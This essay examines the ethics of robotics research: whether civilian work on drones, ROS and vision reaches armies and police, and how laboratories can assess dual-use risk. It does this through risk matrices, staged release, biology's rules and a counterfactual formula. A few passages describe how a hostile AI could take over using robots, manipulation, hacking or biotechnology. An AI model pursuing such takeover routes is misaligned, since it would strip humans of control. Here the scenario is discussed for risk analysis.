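Bogosian evidently wrote a reply to Aguirre's post disputing the calculations about slaughterbots. Bogosian argued that a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres, and that even a better one, flying at 20 km/h, would need half an hour to cover 10 kilometres. By then people would have heard the explosions, warned each other by phone and gone indoors. Making hundreds of thousands of drones would also be a serious industrial project, far beyond a terrorist group. Three years after the film, nobody was publicly developing such machines, which suggested to Bogosian that they were not very easy to make or not very useful.

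The war in Ukraine has since shown that small explosive drones are very useful. They typically cost a few hundred dollars each, more than Aguirre expected, and fly for several kilometres, farther than Bogosian expected. People still pilot most of them, so a mass attack needs many operators. Bogosian's doubts about terrorists have held up better than his doubts about the weapon, because only states with factories and supply lines produce these drones in large numbers.

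In the same reply, Bogosian estimated that automation could save about 650,000 lives over three decades if it cut deaths in wars involving states by a quarter. He conceded that a 10% increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought 10% too pessimistic. On moderate assumptions, a much smaller increase would be enough. If the chance of a nuclear war over those decades is 2% and it would kill two billion people, the expected toll is 40 million deaths, and a relative increase in the risk of less than 2% would cancel out the lives saved. Bogosian's argument therefore holds only if automation reduces the risk of nuclear war or leaves it almost unchanged.

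### The question about robots in general

Around October 2026, someone asked on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whether it is ethical to work on general-purpose robots. An earlier version of the question, *Is it ethical to work on general purpose robots*, was about hackers who might seize millions of robots from homes, care homes and building sites and use them to attack people. The later version is about a small group having millions of robots built and using them to set up a repressive state.

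The asker defined a general-purpose robot strictly, as one that could learn human-like physical tasks on the fly, such as new jobs on a building site, and manufacture more copies of itself on command. The ability to copy itself is what would let a small group acquire an army quickly. No robot on sale comes close to having that ability, and the robots that Unitree or AGIBOT ship today would be general-purpose only in the looser sense.

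The asker complained that they had found some discussion of lethal autonomous weapons but none of the ethics of general-purpose robots. The complaint was largely fair. By about late 2025, LessWrong's index listed only 27 posts on robotics in 17 years, including some on robotaxis and warehouse deliveries. Authors don't always label their posts by topic, though, and a reply to the asker linked to several discussions from 2025 about machines replacing soldiers and workers.

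A commenter called cousin_it gave the most severe answer, that working on such robots is bad because they would help to oppress people directly and would replace the soldiers and workers on whom rulers have always depended. Cousin_it saw the most likely culprits as today's rich and powerful, who would be glad not to need everyone else, rather than "a small group of bad actors". Another commenter agreed and added that replacing an employee with a robot also removes a possible whistleblower.

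The argument applies only to technology that takes the place of people who might have disobeyed. Sceptics objected that it would condemn all dual-use technology, but a better battery or microscope can help a dictator without replacing such people. The argument does apply to AI that replaces civil servants, so anyone who accepts it has to worry about some office software as well as robots.

A second objection was that drones and four-legged robots made for armies are more dangerous than general-purpose robots. That is surely true today, but drones can't do most of the jobs for which a ruler needs people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that robots would cause a takeover, because anyone able to build a vast swarm would already have to be very powerful. The commenter thought it more likely that governments would gradually neglect people whose labour they no longer needed.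 Robots would still cause the harm in that case, but by replacing workers rather than by making a coup possible.

The remaining objection was that work on AI capabilities is much worse than robotics research, because robots lag far behind AI software and an AI with its own goals would be a more dangerous commander of a robot army than a human dictator.

No survey or joint statement shows the mainstream view among AI safety researchers on general-purpose robots. On weapons, the closest evidence is a poll for the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference. Aguirre notes that the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support. Like the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the poll covered prominent AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically.

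### Why robotics might be secondary

One reason to think robotics matters less than AI is that an AI able to do a scientist's work could also do a roboticist's. It could design better hands, write better walking controllers and plan the factories, and it might achieve in one year what today's roboticists would achieve in ten. In that case a roboticist hardly affects when capable robots arrive, while someone who speeds up AI brings forward both the AI and the robots. A hostile AI also may not need robots to defeat people. Bogosian listed manipulating people, hacking and biotechnology among its other options.

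Someone who holds this view can still take autonomous weapons seriously if AGI is far away. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* argues that drones could become a global catastrophic risk only if AGI arrives late compared with simpler AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences are weak, and armies want swarms able to kill civilians. It considers it unlikely that swarms alone could threaten humanity's existence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, by contrast, think autonomous weapons deserve more attention than they get, because the danger from them depends on fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from AGI does.

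Robotics would not be a separate field if it helped to produce AGI. In *Does robotics capabilities research accelerate AGI timelines*, a student considering a career in robots that keep learning from experience asked whether such research would bring AGI sooner. One person said yes, arguing that natural selection produced general intelligence by improving animals' ability to perceive and move. Another begged the student to choose a different career, and a third thought the research was unlikely to be abused and could be very beneficial.

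Recent AI development counts against the argument from evolution. Language models became highly capable by training on text, without bodies, and roboticists then built vision-language-action models on that work. But the student's speciality may be an exception, because a method that lets a robot keep learning on the job might be just as useful to an AI that does office work.

### Do robots set the pace?

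An advanced AI could do great harm without robots. It could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, using people for any physical work, whether or not they understood what they were doing. Keeping control afterwards would be harder, because the AI depends on power lines and chip factories, and as long as people repair and run these, they can stop. A human dictator with a loyal AI would have the same problem. Robots therefore matter mostly because they affect how soon a ruler, human or AI, could do without everyone else.

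A simple model shows whether a roboticist can change that date. Let *A* be the number of years until AI can do a roboticist's job, and *d* the further years it would need to develop and build enough capable robots. Let *H* be the number of years human engineers would take without such help. A ruler can dispense with people only when both the AI and the robots exist, which happens after

$T = \max(A, \min(H, A + d))$

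Suppose *A* is 5, *H* is 20 and *d* is 3. Then *T* is 8, and a breakthrough that cuts *H* to 15 doesn't change *T*, as the sceptics say. But if AI takes 12 years to build the robots, so that *d* is 12, then *T* is 17 and the same breakthrough cuts it to 15. The claim that robotics is secondary therefore depends mainly on *d* being short.

How quickly robots could be built in large numbers depends on factories as much as on intelligence. An AI company can copy software onto a million computers very quickly, but a million robots need motors, gears, batteries and somewhere to assemble them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argued in a separate 2025 essay that AI would first raise physical output by directing human workers, and that robots would build most of the robot factories only at a later stage. They expected this physical growth to follow the rapid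 improvement of AI software and to be slower. During the first stage, people would still do the physical work and could refuse to do it.

Commercial forecasts suggest that about 1.5 million humanoid robots will have shipped by the end of 2030. If shipments in the last quarter of 2026 only match the third, Counterpoint's total for that year will be around 54,000. IDC predicts 750,000 a year by 2030, which implies that output will nearly double each year. The 1.5 million robots would be fewer than the roughly two million people in China's armed forces, and they would belong to many owners in many countries.

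After that, small changes in the growth rate make a large difference to output. If output kept doubling every year, in 2037 it would reach about 100 million, roughly the number of motor vehicles the world makes each year. If it quadrupled every year, as it did between 2025 and 2026, it would pass that figure by 2032. Neither is a forecast, since young industries often grow very fast and then slow down when they run out of customers or parts. But makers could increase production much faster than IDC expects if governments treated robots as a wartime priority and converted car factories.

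*Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), from the think tank RethinkX, goes further and treats any country with enough robots to run its economy as already having a robot army. On this account, a warehouse robot needs only new software and the right equipment to guard a perimeter. That seems plausible for standing watch or carrying supplies, but much less so for fighting, which puts different demands on a robot's armour, radio links and balance. The paper also assumes that one government can command machines belonging to thousands of firms. Still, a ruler could use a robot workforce to break a strike without turning it into an army, because the robots would only need to do the strikers' work.

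If production is what holds robots back, the sceptics' argument is a stronger defence for some roboticists than for others. An advanced AI could probably rediscover a clever walking algorithm very quickly, so publishing one now may not change *T* much. But cheaper motors, durable hands and factories that can turn out millions of robots shorten *d*, because they would already exist when the AI needed them.

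## Whether civilian robotics research reaches armies and police

Someone who withholds a walking controller in case an army uses it is predicting where civilian research ends up, as is someone who publishes it expecting nearly all its users to be warehouses and laboratories. The best evidence for either prediction comes from cases in which somebody has identified a part of a military machine that came from civilian research. Patent studies cover far more research but show a looser connection between civilian work and military use, and lists of companies with military customers show an even looser one.

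### Civilian parts in military machines

The American government has openly reused ROS for military purposes. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes ROS-M as an ecosystem for military robots, based on open-source ROS, in which government and industry developers share compatible packages. Towler and Bries (2018), in *ROS-Military*, hoped that a central registry of such packages would greatly speed up the development of autonomous vehicles.

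The Pentagon got ROS's basic message-passing layer for free, including years of volunteers' work on it, but the rest took a long time. By 2021 the government had been developing ROS-M for nearly a decade, according to Robotics & Automation News (2021), partly because it wanted tight control over code that came from an open community. The ROS developers then moved on to a second version and planned to end support for the first in 2025. The Pentagon had to pay a team of contractors to move its ground-vehicle software to the new version, as Robotics 24/7's *DoD Chooses Stratom for Stage II of Modular Autonomy and Robotic Software* reports. Military code can also reach civilian researchers. The recording tool that the Army released in 2020 is open to every ROS user, so a laboratory that builds hospital robots may be using it.

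Ukrainian drone makers needed much less time to reuse Betaflight. The program already kept the aircraft stable, so the remaining work was to add an explosive charge and a way to set it off, find radio links that could survive Russian jamming, and train pilots. Betaflight grew out of a hobbyist program from about 2010, not a robotics laboratory. That earlier program used the motion sensors from Nintendo Wii controllers.

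Righetti and Boulanin write that armed groups such as the Islamic State have misused commercial drones and open-source software such as QGround for almost a decade, both to attack people and to get around no-fly zones. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State members fitted shop-bought camera drones with a simple release mechanism and put plastic tails on grenades so that they fell nose first, which took workshop labour rather than engineering research. QGround, usually known as QGroundControl, lets a user plan a route on a map and follow the aircraft's position. It grew out of a student drone project at ETH Zurich, which makes this one of the few cases with a fairly short path from a university to an armed group. But the group's camera drones could fly with the manufacturer's own software, so it is unclear how much QGroundControl added.

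The Russian Lancet is a loitering munition, which circles over an area and then dives on a target. It contains a Jetson TX2, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sold for robots, drones and smart cameras. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the Lancet uses it to track targets autonomously, and that Ukraine's former commander-in-chief considered the weapon particularly hard to defend against. The module was essential and saved the Russians from designing a compact processor able to run neural networks, but they still had to do most of the work, developing the airframe, the warhead and the tracking software.

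These cases leave little doubt that civilian robotics reaches armies and armed groups. They are weaker evidence that research does, because the users mostly took mature products and packages. The cases are also few, and they became known because someone opened up a captured weapon or an army publicised its software. Nobody knows how many published robotics projects have never had a military user. Righetti and Boulanin want the profession to record such cases systematically, including which technology people used, where and for what, and suggest that a committee of the engineering society IEEE could do it.

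### From vision papers to surveillance patents

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues did a more systematic study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025). They examined papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main meetings, and the patents that cited them. The study covered more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025).

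The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces and limbs, their behaviour while shopping, or the homes and streets they were in. The researchers found that papers often referred to people as "objects", which makes the surveillance harder to notice. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT as the three institutions that produced the most research of this kind. Carnegie Mellon and MIT are also leading robotics universities.

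The fivefold rise partly reflects the growth of CVPR itself, which was several times larger in the 2010s than in the 1990s. The 90% figure also depends on a broad category. A delivery robot that detects pedestrians to avoid hitting them extracts data about people, as a police camera does. The police could use the same detector, which is a reason for concern, but it doesn't mean that 90% of vision research serves surveillance.

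A patent citation also doesn't show that anyone has deployed the cited method. A lawyer or patent examiner may have added the citation, the invention may not need the method, and many patents never lead to a product. Citations can miss real uses too, because a police contractor can download a detector and use it without patenting anything. The study is therefore good evidence that ideas from vision research regularly appear in plans for watching people, and weaker evidence about how many people are watched as a result.

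There seems to be no comparable study of robotics papers on walking, grasping or navigation. The vision results partly apply to robotics, since a robot has to see a person to follow them. But they provide little evidence about walking or grasping, and a citation study would probably be less informative there, because a company that improves a walking robot may keep the method secret or publish code instead of a paper.

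Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, searched websites, news reports and six databases for military or surveillance work by 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three leading computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found that 44% of these sponsors had ties to such work, 136 to military work and 70 only to surveillance. About three in ten of the sponsors with ties did not disclose them publicly. Twelve of the 14 business categories they compared, including robotics, had substantial involvement. The exceptions were visual search and video editing.

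Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that this is a correlation and can't show that sponsorship led to any particular military use. A large company with one defence contract counts as much as a firm that does only defence work, and the figures don't show whether either used anything presented at a conference.

In 2020 a workshop on fair face recognition ran a competition to reduce errors related to gender and skin colour. It attracted 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. The prizes, of €1,000 or less, were provided by AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company whose systems the authorities use in the occupied Palestinian territory. Face recognition tends to work worst on people who aren't white, so a company that sells it for use on Palestinians has a commercial reason to want it fairer. The participants may well have been trying to protect people from discrimination. It isn't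 known whether their entries improved AnyVision's products.

### Why transfer can be slow

In *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), the arms-control researcher Maaike Verbruggen argued that both supporters and skeptics of a ban on autonomous weapons underestimated how hard it is for an army to obtain civilian technology and make it useful. At the time, supporters often cited civilian progress as a reason to ban the weapons urgently, while skeptics cited it as a reason no ban could work.

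Armies have trouble adopting civilian technology partly for institutional reasons. Defence ministries buy slowly and bureaucratically, and many technology companies can earn more elsewhere with less trouble. Defence and civilian engineers rarely know each other, and some civilian engineers refuse to cooperate, as some at Google did over Project Maven. There are also technical obstacles. An army can't take a finished program, "change the names of a few variables and add a machine gun", as Verbruggen put it in a passage that Utrecht University quotes. A learning system needs labelled examples of what it will encounter, and war produces fewer regular patterns than traffic does.

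The obstacles vary by country. In Israel, where most people do military service, Verbruggen reported that 90% of technology workers are veterans, so they know what soldiers need and whom to ask. In China, the line between public and private companies is less clear. The argument therefore fits the United States and much of Europe better than it fits Israel and China, two of the countries most active in military robotics.

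Patents provide some evidence that weapons makers draw little on civilian AI research. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022) examined 5,365 AI and weapons patents from European Union countries, published between January 2008 and June 2018. Of these, 724 cited earlier patents, and none of their 2,438 citations linked an AI patent with a weapons patent. Weapons makers mostly built on weapons technology, and the German arms company Rheinmetall cited its own patents 231 times.

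A result of zero is striking, but the search could have missed a lot. Schmid and colleagues used a single patent class for AI and left out robotics, and a method for following an object in video may well belong to another class. Governments can also keep military patents secret, and the period studied ended before most of the recent progress in AI. The result does count against the idea that civilian AI passed easily and visibly into European weapons in those years. It doesn't contradict the *Nature* study, which counted citations of papers and concerned surveillance. Software that recognises people needs much less adaptation for surveillance than for weapons.

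*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the civilian methods of fortiss, a Munich research institute that wants to do more defence work, and lists what each method lacks for military use. For example, fortiss has software that tests automatic emergency brakes by searching a simulator for situations in which the car fails to stop in time. With only the definition of failure changed, the same software could search for jamming that makes a drone lose its way or misidentify a target. But the institute has so far tested it only on ordinary faults and unusual traffic, not against an enemy trying to deceive it.

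Wireless networking has a similar gap. Fortiss has shown that messages can travel reliably over an intact network, and that devices in rescue work can store messages and pass them on when the network is broken. Switching between these modes while someone jams the signal remains unsolved. Sofia and colleagues do not expect to test their whole approach under realistic military conditions until 2029 or 2030. An institute seeking defence contracts has reason to emphasise how much paid work remains, but equally to describe its existing methods as nearly ready.

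### What Ukraine changed

The war in Ukraine seems at first to refute Verbruggen. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, attributes 60–70% of Russian losses in 2024 to drones, many of them derived from hobby aircraft. It also describes laboratories and factories upgrading weapons soon after learning how the last version performed in battle. CEPA's *Civilian technology is key to European defense* says many of the war's decisive technologies came from companies with both civilian and military customers.

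The war, however, mostly removed institutional obstacles. Volunteers and soldiers bought drones without waiting for a procurement office, and engineers who might have refused military work in peacetime had a reason to do it. *Wartime Ukraine Defence Innovation Ecosystem Formation through Drone Technologies* describes how this grassroots effort led to a new generation of Ukrainian manufacturers, who cut costs and adapted their drones to the army's needs. The government set up Brave1, its defence technology cluster, only in 2023, after much of this had happened. ISDP (2026), a Stockholm think tank, considers the boundary between civilian and military innovation to have blurred in the resulting system.

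The technical difficulty remained, and Ukrainian makers dealt with it by trial and error. When jamming defeated one radio link, they tried another. Their drones cost a few hundred dollars each, so they could afford frequent failures. An army can't develop an armoured vehicle or a fighter aircraft that way. RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* distinguishes between minimal products, which do just enough to be worth using, off-the-shelf military systems, and "boutique" weapons. Ukraine has shown that civilian technology can be turned into minimal products within months. ROS-M took years because the Pentagon wanted a dependable common base for many vehicles.

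Once civilian technology works in a weapon, adding autonomy to it may be easier than Verbruggen expected. Russell (2022) argues that open-source AI and light onboard computers are enough to turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon, and that nobody could practically stop the resulting code from spreading. The Lancet's tracking computer makes the first claim credible. The second is harder to judge, because code written for one drone's camera and motors may need considerable changes to run on another's, and armies have good reason to keep their best versions secret.

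Ukraine also complicates the question of what counts as transferring civilian research. A company that designs a drone for the army from the start isn't transferring it the way a hobby program's developers did, even if its engineers learned their trade on civilian robots. FONAS's *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), which argues for keeping civilian and military research apart, says that products designed for civilian use aren't optimised for military use, and vice versa. It also says that armies save development costs by using civilian research. Both claims can be true, because adapting an existing part may still be much cheaper than developing a new one.

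### Police and border robots

Drone technology may now return from the battlefield to civilian agencies. EUISS expects Ukrainian manufacturers to sell drones for fighting forest fires and helping police track criminals. A drone trained to follow soldiers between trees would need little change for police work, and the mountain rescuers' person-following system already does something similar.

The best-known use of a police robot against a person did not depend on recent research. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated it. The police chief, David Brown, said that officers had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. The robot had essentially no AI, and a person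 controlled every movement. The case shows that police who already own a sturdy robot with an arm can turn it into a weapon with little work, and it gives no reason to think that a paper on robot learning would have made a difference.

New York's robot dog has a clearer connection to research, because its maker, Boston Dynamics, was spun off from MIT. The city's police leased one of the company's Spot robots in 2020. It carried cameras but no weapon. After a video showed it at a public-housing building, residents and politicians objected that the police were bringing military-looking surveillance into poor neighbourhoods. The department ended the $94,000 lease early, in April 2021. But the city made no lasting rule against the robots, and two years later, under a new mayor, the department bought two for $750,000.

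Such robots have since become fairly common. Boston Dynamics told Bloomberg in November 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical police teams in the United States and Canada used Spot. Much of this work protects people. A robot can look behind a door so that a frightened officer doesn't have to decide whether to shoot. During a 2024 standoff in Massachusetts, a man fired at a state police Spot instead of at an officer. But the number of teams with a robot doesn't show how often they use it to inspect a suspicious bag and how often to intimidate someone.

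Border and immigration agencies are buying robots too. In 2025 American immigration police paid about $78,000 for a robot that can scout and release smoke. In November of that year UBTECH won a contract worth 264 million yuan, about $37 million, for humanoids at crossings between China and Vietnam. They were meant to guide travellers, help with patrols and move goods. Directing a queue is not coercive, but a robot that already stands at a border post and films everyone who passes could take on other duties after a software update. Foundation has held talks about using its Phantom humanoid for border patrols, which shows that the company wants to sell it for that purpose but not that the robot can do the work.

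There is strong evidence that civilian robots reach the police, but little evidence of how the police use them. Most of that evidence comes from news reports and companies that sell robots. These sources tend to cover dramatic incidents and large contracts, and are less likely to mention routine uses, such as a robot stationed outside a migrant hostel every night.

### Whether the use depended on one paper

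Even perfect records of what an army used would not show that it needed any particular laboratory's work. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones that ran ArduPilot, an open-source program separate from Betaflight. If Betaflight had never existed, Ukrainian makers would probably have adapted ArduPilot or another rival for their small attack drones, perhaps with a few months' delay. All these programs correct errors with the same basic method, which engineers first worked out about a century ago for steering ships.

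The same is true of newer methods. Suppose ten teams have each published software that could keep a vehicle in a drone's sights for the last few seconds of flight. An army uses one team's software, but it would have used another's if that team had published nothing, so the weapon didn't depend on any one team. If none of the ten had published, though, the army would have had to do the work itself. Evidence that civilian research feeds military use therefore supports claims about a field much more strongly than claims about any one of its members. A list of documented uses can't establish a person's counterfactual impact, which is the difference their own decision makes.

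A laboratory that knows of no military users may still have several, because anyone can install a ROS package without citing it, and weapons companies don't usually disclose whose mapping code they have copied.

Better evidence of dependence would have to show how much time a weapons project would lose without a civilian component. It might come from engineers who had tried the alternatives and could say how many months a particular package had saved them, or from a project that stalled when its civilian supplier withdrew. Sanctions provide a crude test of this kind for hardware, because they are intended to cut off a part like the Jetson and leave the weapon's maker to find a substitute. Published code can't be tested this way because nobody can withdraw it once it is public.

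## Methods for deciding whether to do or publish a project

A laboratory cannot recall published code, so it has to decide how much to release before it knows who will use it. Engineers and biologists usually make such decisions through risk assessment, in which they identify how a project could cause harm and how to reduce that harm. Another approach comes largely from AI safety and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. This approach compares what happens if a person does the work with what would happen otherwise.

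An imaginary example shows how the two approaches differ. A university laboratory has written software that lets a small drone navigate by camera, without satellite signals. The software tracks how distinctive points, such as the corner of a window, shift from one frame to the next, and combines this with motion sensor readings to work out how the drone has moved. Small errors add up over a long flight, so another module corrects them by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images.

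Drones with this software could inspect mines and search collapsed buildings, where satellite signals don't reach. An attack drone could also use the software to keep flying when the enemy jams those signals. The laboratory is deciding whether to put the whole package online.

### Scoring the risk

Righetti and Boulanin adapt ordinary risk management to robotics. A laboratory works out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be, then decides whether the risk is tolerable and what to do about it. The misuses of navigation software are fairly obvious, but judging how likely they are may take knowledge that roboticists lack, such as how well armies can already fly through jamming. This is one reason to involve outsiders.

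The likelihood of misuse depends mainly on how much work a misuser would still have to do, so a tested package scores higher than a paper. Severity depends on who or what would be harmed, how widely and how often, and whether the misuse would cause the harm directly or through a longer chain of events. An army could use the navigation software in thousands of attacks, so the laboratory might reasonably rate the severity as high.

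The laboratory then scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. Righetti and Boulanin show the combinations in a three-by-three grid and explain in its caption what each range of scores requires. The following table uses invented scores for the navigation software, and its last two columns show how the scores are classified under the grid and the caption.

| What the laboratory releases | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Grid | Caption |
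|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full package, open to all | 3 | 3 | 9 | High | High |
| The full package, for vetted users only | 2 | 3 | 6 | High | Medium and high |
| A paper without code | 1 | 3 | 3 | Medium | Low |

The grid and the caption conflict. The caption defines low risk as 1–3, medium as 4–6 and high as 6–9, so a score of 6 is both medium and high. A medium risk calls for measures to reduce it, while a high one calls for reducing it drastically or avoiding it. The laboratory therefore can't tell whether releasing the package only to vetted users is enough of a precaution. A score of 3 is medium in the grid but low in the caption, where it may need no action. Righetti and Boulanin offer the matrix only as an example, and the conflict is easy to fix by following the grid, which treats 1 and 2 as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 6 and 9 as high.

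A harder problem is that the matrix multiplies ranks as if they were quantities. An unlikely catastrophe (1 × 3) and a likely nuisance (3 × 1) both score 3. But a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people means ten expected deaths, which is far worse than a 90% chance of one sprained ankle. The matrix is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but a laboratory shouldn't use it to settle a case in which the worst outcome is extreme.

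Once the laboratory has a score, it can accept the risk and publish, avoid it by pausing the work or keeping the work private, mitigate it with safeguards, or transfer it by alerting colleagues or a government. "Transfer" is a slightly odd word here, because a warning makes the software less dangerous only if somebody acts on it.

The matrix doesn't include benefits, so the laboratory has to weigh those separately. Righetti and Boulanin admit that this is partly subjective, so they recommend including a range of views and explaining the decision publicly. A mine-rescue team and a family living near a front line, for example, would probably weigh the navigation software very differently.

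### Between open and closed release

For most projects, researchers can choose an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Righetti and Boulanin describe a range of such options, several of which would suit the navigation software.

The most promising method may be to publish a project without the part that military use requires. A drone needs satellite images to cross 20 kilometres of enemy territory but not to search a collapsed building, so a laboratory could keep the image-matching module private and publish the rest of its drone software. A skilled team could write its own module, but this would take time. In 2022, drug researchers similarly reported that their software could design toxic molecules but withheld the details.

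The laboratory could also give the full package only to users who identify themselves, state their purpose and accept its terms. This would stop casual misuse, but the control fails once an approved user passes on a copy. Releasing a compiled program instead of source code would make it harder to remove safeguards, such as a limit on where the drone can fly. It would also make the software less useful to other researchers, who need to see how it works.

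With a staged release, the laboratory would publish one component at a time and watch for misuse in between, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives two reasons for expanding the use of a risky technology slowly: people learn how dangerous it is, and they gain time to develop protections. Its model allows for harms becoming harder to mitigate as the technology spreads. The laboratory would get these benefits only if somebody used the time to look for misuse and develop protections. Six months without reported misuse is weak evidence of safety if nobody is checking captured drones for the software.

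### Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap

A single laboratory can't do all this well alone, so Righetti and Boulanin propose a four-part roadmap for the whole field.

The first part is education. They want teachers to cover misuse in core robotics courses, for instance while students design a particular robot, because students tend to see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. Current teachers would need training too.

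Next, funders, journals and conferences would reward risk assessment. A funder could require an assessment with each application, and a conference could treat a good one as a research contribution and have reviewers judge it. Prizes would be easier to introduce because the whole profession wouldn't have to agree on a standard.

The third part is moderating the spread of high-risk material. Professional societies could sort robotics work into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk. Researchers would publish low-risk work as they do now, riskier work would go through screening or have restricted access, and mainstream journals and conferences would reject unacceptable work. Preprint servers for biology and medicine already screen papers for safety risks. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that companies and governments could use such a system as a pretext for secrecy, and want clear rules to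 prevent this.

Finally, the profession would define which uses of robots it considers off-limits. Proponents of this approach think the industry's 2022 pledge against arming general-purpose robots was too narrow. Laboratories could put their own limits into licences, which would give them grounds to withdraw access, refuse updates or sue. Such licences might restrain a university or a company that values its reputation, but they are unlikely to deter an armed group.

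The proposals on education and rewards seem feasible now, and a laboratory head could start by holding a seminar. Screening and red lines need an agreement that roboticists don't have, since some refuse all military work and others consider it a duty. A committee with members from both groups might well classify the navigation software differently depending on which army would use it.

### How biology handles dual-use research

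Biologists have much stricter rules than roboticists. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. It lists seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
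- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The ban covers research that seeks, achieves, or carries a substantial risk of one of these outcomes, if it could also have serious consequences for society. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones focus on what the research might lead to.

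Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project might be of concern. If it might, they and a panel of at least five qualified members at their institution analyse its risks and benefits. An independent national body then reviews the projects that an agency is considering funding, ideally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who said their work raised no concern. Anyone whose project unexpectedly turns out to involve banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report this can make a researcher ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

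The policy is less strict about publication. Researchers may have to tell a journal about the risks before submitting a paper, but editors only have to "consider" a stricter review.

Some biologists think the rules go too far. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The rules apply mainly to research at institutions that take federal money.

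Robotics researchers could borrow much of the procedure. The navigation laboratory could write down its assessment before starting, ask people outside the project to check it, and repeat the assessment if the software worked much better than expected. The list of outcomes would be harder to copy, because an outcome such as "lets a drone fly without satellite signals" describes what both an attacker and a mine-rescue team want.

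Biology's rules also rely on a physical step that robotics software doesn't need. The American policy generally allows purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, and applies once someone plans to make them. A similar rule in robotics would exempt the navigation software entirely, because the code is the finished product and anyone can buy a drone to run it on.

Righetti and Boulanin cite companies that make DNA to order as a model for controlling access to code, because these companies commonly check who their customers are and what they want. These checks still have gaps, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress needs to extend US screening rules beyond federally funded science.

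### Counterfactual impact

Risk assessment covers what could happen after the laboratory publishes but leaves out what would happen if it didn't. If a rival is going to release similar software next month, the laboratory's decision matters much less than the score of 9 suggests.

A laboratory's counterfactual impact is the difference its own decision makes. For research, that difference is often a matter of time, since a project lets people do something sooner than they otherwise would. The impact of releasing the navigation software is then roughly

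$I = s_c b - s_m h$

where *s_c* is the number of months by which the release speeds up civilian users, *b* is the benefit for each of those months, *s_m* is the number of months by which it speeds up harmful users, and *h* is the harm for each of those months.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that without the release, rescue teams would get equivalent software ten months later and attackers would get it three months later. The software helps rescue teams save two more lives a month and lets attackers kill five more people a month. Releasing it then saves 20 lives and leads to 15 deaths, a net gain of five lives. If attackers would otherwise have needed six months, the release leads to 30 deaths, a net loss of ten lives. Releasing the software saves lives on balance only if attackers would otherwise have got it in less than four months.

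The formula can also compare different releases. Suppose attackers would have needed six months, but leaving out the image-matching module cuts their gain to one month and the rescue teams' gain to eight. The partial release then saves 16 lives and leads to five deaths, so it does more good than publishing everything or nothing.

The release also speeds up some users more than others. A major army probably has engineers working on the same problem, so the release may save it little time, but a militia with no engineers might gain years. Whether the extra deaths count only as harm depends on who is fighting and why. Someone who thinks researchers should help a country defend itself might count that country's use of the software as a benefit.

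The main weakness is that the laboratory has to guess the most important numbers. Although it can ask rescue teams what they need, it can't ask an armed group how far along its engineers are. People who want to publish also have an incentive to believe that rivals are close behind. Writing down a range before deciding is a partial safeguard. If attackers might gain one to eight months, the effect of full release could range from 15 lives saved to 20 lost, and the laboratory should admit that the formula hasn't settled the question.

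### "Someone else will do it"

Researchers who defend risky work often say that if they don't do it, someone else will. In the formula, this means both speed-ups are close to zero. This is sometimes true, for example when three equally good navigation packages are already online and withholding a fourth would protect nobody.

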